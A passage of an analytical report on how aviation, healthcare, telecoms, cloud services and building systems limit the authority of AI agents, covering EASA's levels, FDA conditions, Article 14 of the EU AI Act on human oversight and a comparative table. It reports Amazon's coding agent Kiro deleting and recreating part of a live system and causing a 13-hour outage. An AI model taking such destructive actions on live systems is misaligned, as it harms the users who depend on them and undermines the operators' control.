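The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how it shares work with people. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning has three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or analyse a situation |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action |
| 2A | Decides and acts on tasks that a person has assigned, and that person can override it |
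| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, adjusting who does what |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone, with a person who steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone, with no person able to override it |

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. It is mainly for systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, so little of it applies to agents built on language models. EASA planned a further proposal to apply the specifications in particular areas of aviation, so the current text is a step in rulemaking and doesn't allow an airline to install anything.

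Aviation rules that predate AI agents already reserve some critical decisions for people. US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In Europe, authorised certifying staff must sign a release before an aircraft returns to service after maintenance. An agent could rank the repairs or draft the paperwork, but it can't sign the release.

EASA has been just as careful about removing pilots from the cockpit, concluding in 2025 that it could not yet show that one pilot at the controls during cruise is as safe as two. The use of AI agents in air traffic control is also at the research stage. In Project Bluebird, the British air traffic company NATS and its academic partners have tested agents on a digital copy of the airspace, where a mistake can't cause a real collision.

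### Hospitals

In the United States, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

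The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Under its earlier guidance, the FDA generally treated software as a device if the software gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Now, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still expects to regulate software for urgent decisions, because a doctor has no time to review the reasoning. Software that advises patients directly gets no exemption.

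The fourth condition can be met even if the doctor never checks the basis of the recommendation. In their review of building systems, Neubauer and colleagues warn that a language model can explain its recommendation coherently and persuasively and still be wrong about the reason for it. A doctor who reads such an explanation may still not have reviewed the basis of the recommendation.

Some medical software, regulated as a device, also operates without expert review of each output. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation of the image. In the supporting trial of 900 patients, the system identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease. Some automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every five minutes while the patient sleeps. Neither product is an agent and, as with a protective relay, experts review the product in advance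 instead of each output.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to add a notice saying so and explain how to reach a person. They can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. The law separates administrative messages from clinical ones, as the invented utility separated bills from water quality. But it allows unreviewed clinical messages if they carry a notice, even though a notice doesn't help a patient recognise a wrong dose.

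Hospitals widely use AI to draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, and the clinician then signs the notes. The hospital policy by Arora and colleagues sets a similar rule for discharge papers. Utah's prescription programme is an exception that the state allows only as an experiment.

### Telecoms and cloud services

Telecoms companies have their own scale of autonomy, defined by the industry association TM Forum. It runs from level 0, at which people operate the network manually, to level 5, at which the network runs itself under all conditions. At level 3, a system can respond by itself in certain conditions, and at level 4 it can do so across more complicated parts of the network. Companies use the scale to set targets, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether anyone should trust a system to change the network.

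A more useful scale for deciding what to delegate ties each level to permissions and checks. Bilal and colleagues define a level *k* as

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ read, *T*ₖ write, *G*ₖ),

where the first term is the set of tools with which the agent may read, the second is the set with which it may change something, and *G*ₖ is the set of checks it cannot bypass.

Bilal and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that slows down after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes, searches the logs and proposes switching off the new feature. The proposal then goes through policy checks and a test of properties that must always hold. The change first reaches a small part of the system, and software reverses it if measurements get worse. Bilal and colleagues caution that although engineers have spent many years testing programs that verify network changes, those tests don't show that an agent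 uses the programs well.

Cloud companies already sell agents with write access. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents in cloud services, has a review mode and an autonomous mode. In review mode, the agent waits for approval before it changes anything, while in autonomous mode it acts within the permissions the customer has given it. The customer chooses the mode and doesn't need a regulator's approval.

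Companies may become more cautious about agents after an accident. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated part of a live system two months earlier, which interrupted a cost-tracking service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, but both could have contributed, because an agent can't make this kind of mistake without permission to change the system. Amazon said it had since required peer review for access to live systems.

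People also cause serious outages when they skip review. In February 2024, an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment to the company's mobile network. The resulting outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls. The US Federal Communications Commission found that AT&T had not followed its own procedures and that nobody had peer-reviewed the change. The peer review requirement would also have applied to a change proposed by an agent.

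### What a review of building systems can show

In September 2026, Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies on building systems and classified them into four groups by who made the final decision. In the first group, the model advises and a person decides. In the second, the model produces something, such as a simulation file, and a person reviews it before use. In the other two, the model issues commands without approval, in one group where little can go wrong and in the other where safety is at stake.

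No study gave a model unsupervised control where safety was at stake. Four studies let a model act alone in low-risk comfort or advisory settings. At least three of these four were run only in simulation, so even the low-risk studies provide little evidence from real buildings.

The best field evidence comes from an office with 30 workers, where a model set the air conditioning for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. The trial's researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% gain in comfort. Neubauer and colleagues don't count this among the four autonomous studies, perhaps because the workers gave the model feedback, although its settings controlled real equipment. Another reader could classify the trial differently. One person coded all the studies, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have agreed.

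The literature review covers published research, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies do. Its 66 studies are not a random sample of all uses. If they were, the rule of three would put unsupervised high-risk control below about 4.5% of uses. The review includes only English-language, peer-reviewed papers in Scopus up to March 2026, and leaves out preprints and suppliers' reports. A company that lets an agent run its boilers also has little reason to write a journal article about it, especially if the agent failed.

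None of the peer-reviewed studies among the 66 that Neubauer and colleagues examined gave a model unsupervised control of a building's safety equipment. The reviewers instead recommend trials in which models tidy up sensor names, search manuals, explain a controller's decisions or help engineers build simulations. For fast control, they prefer conventional methods, partly because agents take seconds to minutes to respond. These judgements are reasonable, though the reviewers disclose that members of their team wrote two of the studies, including one of the three the team considers nearly ready.

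### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands

The AI Act is the closest thing to a common rule on human oversight in Europe. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

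- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work. An employee who would lose a bonus for pressing the stop button arguably lacks the authority the Act requires.

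Article 14 sets no hit rate, no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee. It also doesn't generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. If the invented utility's dosing agent set a dose every five minutes while a trained operator watched and could stop it, the arrangement could satisfy Article 14 even though nobody reviewed the individual doses. Protection would then depend mostly on a safety envelope.

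The legislators wrote a stricter rule for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. No such requirement applies to water or electricity. A mistaken match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and there is usually time to check it, whereas two people can't confirm every adjustment of a pump.

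The duty to be aware of automation bias is the least convincing of the five. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists. A provider can use a training course to warn operators about the bias without changing how often they accept wrong answers. To make oversight effective, as the Act requires, an organisation would have to measure its effectiveness by planting errors.

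Under the July 2026 amendment, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as such a change. The Act leaves detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law, and therefore largely to EASA.

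### Why the sectors draw different lines

All these sectors let AI read and draft with few formalities, but they are stricter when its output can change equipment, treatment or a live network. They differ most over who may approve that change. Reactor operators, pilots and doctors hold personal licences, which a regulator can withdraw. Most network engineers have no such licence, so their employers decide who may approve changes.

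The severity of the consequences only partly explains what sectors delegate. An insulin pump doses insulin without review even though an error can kill the user, while an engineer makes the final decision in a grid study that will have no effect for years. The pump has one job, which its maker had to show it does safely. A planning agent handles many different documents, and there is no comparable evidence that it does so safely.

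The pump must act too quickly to wait for a doctor, but waiting a few hours for the engineer's decision hardly matters in a study that used to need two weeks of data preparation. Sometimes nobody is available to decide. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, can land certain small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, and a passenger can start it with a button. Waiting for a pilot's approval in that situation would be worse than any likely mistake by the system.

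Reversibility is a good explanation for the freedom cloud companies give their agents. The companies can try a change on a few machines and often restore the previous version within minutes, while a doctor can't take back a drug the patient has swallowed. But not every network failure can be reversed quickly or completely. AT&T's network took at least 12 hours to recover, and restoring it didn't help the people who had been unable to call an ambulance.

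Legal history probably explains the remaining differences between sectors. People can die when a telecoms network that carries emergency calls fails, much as they can when a power grid fails, yet grid operators need a certificate and network engineers usually need only their employer's approval. The two sectors acquired their rules at different times, and nobody seems to have decided that telecoms failures matter less. The same difference now applies to agents.

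### Whether the limits are too strict or too loose

People who find the limits too strict can point to long delays in connecting power projects to the grid. According to T&D World, more than 2,000 gigawatts of power stations and storage were waiting for a connection to the US transmission grid at the end of 2025, and the projects that started operating that year had typically spent more than five years in the process. Amazon says there aren't enough qualified engineers to do the connection studies. POWER reports that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a government conference it was "crazy" that operators examine only a handful of scenarios out of billions of plausible ones. He said his AI models can finish some connection studies in minutes.

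Automation can also improve reliability. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a simulation of one bitterly cold week in Europe, in which AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Most of that benefit would disappear if an official had to approve each adjustment.

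Another objection to rules that require a licensed person is that they apply regardless of the evidence about how well an agent performs. An agent that outperformed every certified grid operator in a million simulated emergencies still couldn't fill the operator's post. Such a rule protects the public only while people do the job better than the agent or add something it lacks.

These arguments are strongest for work that is slow to do and easy to check. Duke's reported saving came from data preparation, and its engineers still made the decisions, so the example doesn't show that final approval causes the delays. The building systems in RAND's model adjust temperatures within a narrow range, so their success is weak evidence about agents that write their own commands.

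The opposite complaint is that the limits are too loose, mostly because of what the rules leave out. NERC's 15-minute test doesn't cover damage that takes longer to appear. The FDA's conditions and Article 14 require that a person be able to review or intervene, but neither requires proof that the person catches mistakes. Microsoft's customers can turn on autonomous mode for a service without knowing that a hospital depends on it.

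Many agents together can also cause problems that no reviewer of a single action would notice. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which a grid's overall performance began to slip as researchers gave AI to more of its operators. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected ones. Each action could have looked reasonable to the person who approved it. The result comes from a working paper and a simulated grid, but current rules for individual operators don't address this risk.

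It is hard to call the limits on agents' direct control of dangerous equipment too strict while there is so little evidence about how agents perform there. The limits should loosen as that evidence accumulates, but licensing rules currently provide no way to take it into account. The limits look too loose for advice, prepared data and slow omissions. A wrong number in a planning file can get further than a wrong command, because a command to a reactor or a grid has to pass a licensed operator or an automatic safeguard, while often nobody has to check the file.

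The table shows the usual degree of authority for tasks in each sector. "In use" means staff rely on the system for real work. Entries without a status describe a rule, a policy or a recommended design.

| Task | Usual degree of authority | Main reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a nuclear plant's documents | Read; in use | Staff still read the documents | PG&E |
| Prepare data for grid-connection studies | Propose; in use | Engineers have time to decide | T&D World |
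| Request missing grid-planning documents | Act and report; pilot | A needless request costs little | Haufe |
| Analyse data in a grid control room | Read; pilot | A command could interrupt supply | Haufe |
| Verify maintenance requests for grid equipment | Advise; pilot | A wrong recommendation can spread | Latitude Media |
| Fill a real-time grid operator's post | Not delegated | The post requires a certified person | NERC |
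| Work a reactor's controls | Not delegated, apart from fixed automatic systems | Direct effect on the reactor | US nuclear regulations |
| Guide an operator through a reactor procedure | Advise or propose; simulator only | The operator keeps authority | Xiao and colleagues |
| Help a pilot choose an action | Advise; proposed rules | The pilot has final authority | EASA |
| Release an aircraft after maintenance | Not delegated | Authorised staff must certify the work | EU aviation rules |
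| Recommend a treatment to a doctor | Advise | The doctor must be able to review the basis | FDA |
| Write to patients about clinical matters | Act and report with a notice, or propose | Patients should know that AI wrote the message | California law |
| Draft discharge instructions | Propose | The patient may act on an error at home | Arora and colleagues |
| Diagnose a network fault | Read and advise | Evidence is strongest for these tasks | Bilal and colleagues |
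| Change a network's configuration | Propose; separate controls carry it out | An error can spread to many users | Zhang and colleagues |
| Repair a cloud service | Propose, or act and report if the customer allows it; in use | Many changes are quick to reverse | Microsoft |
| Adjust an office's temperature | Act and report; pilot | The likely harm is discomfort | Neubauer and colleagues |
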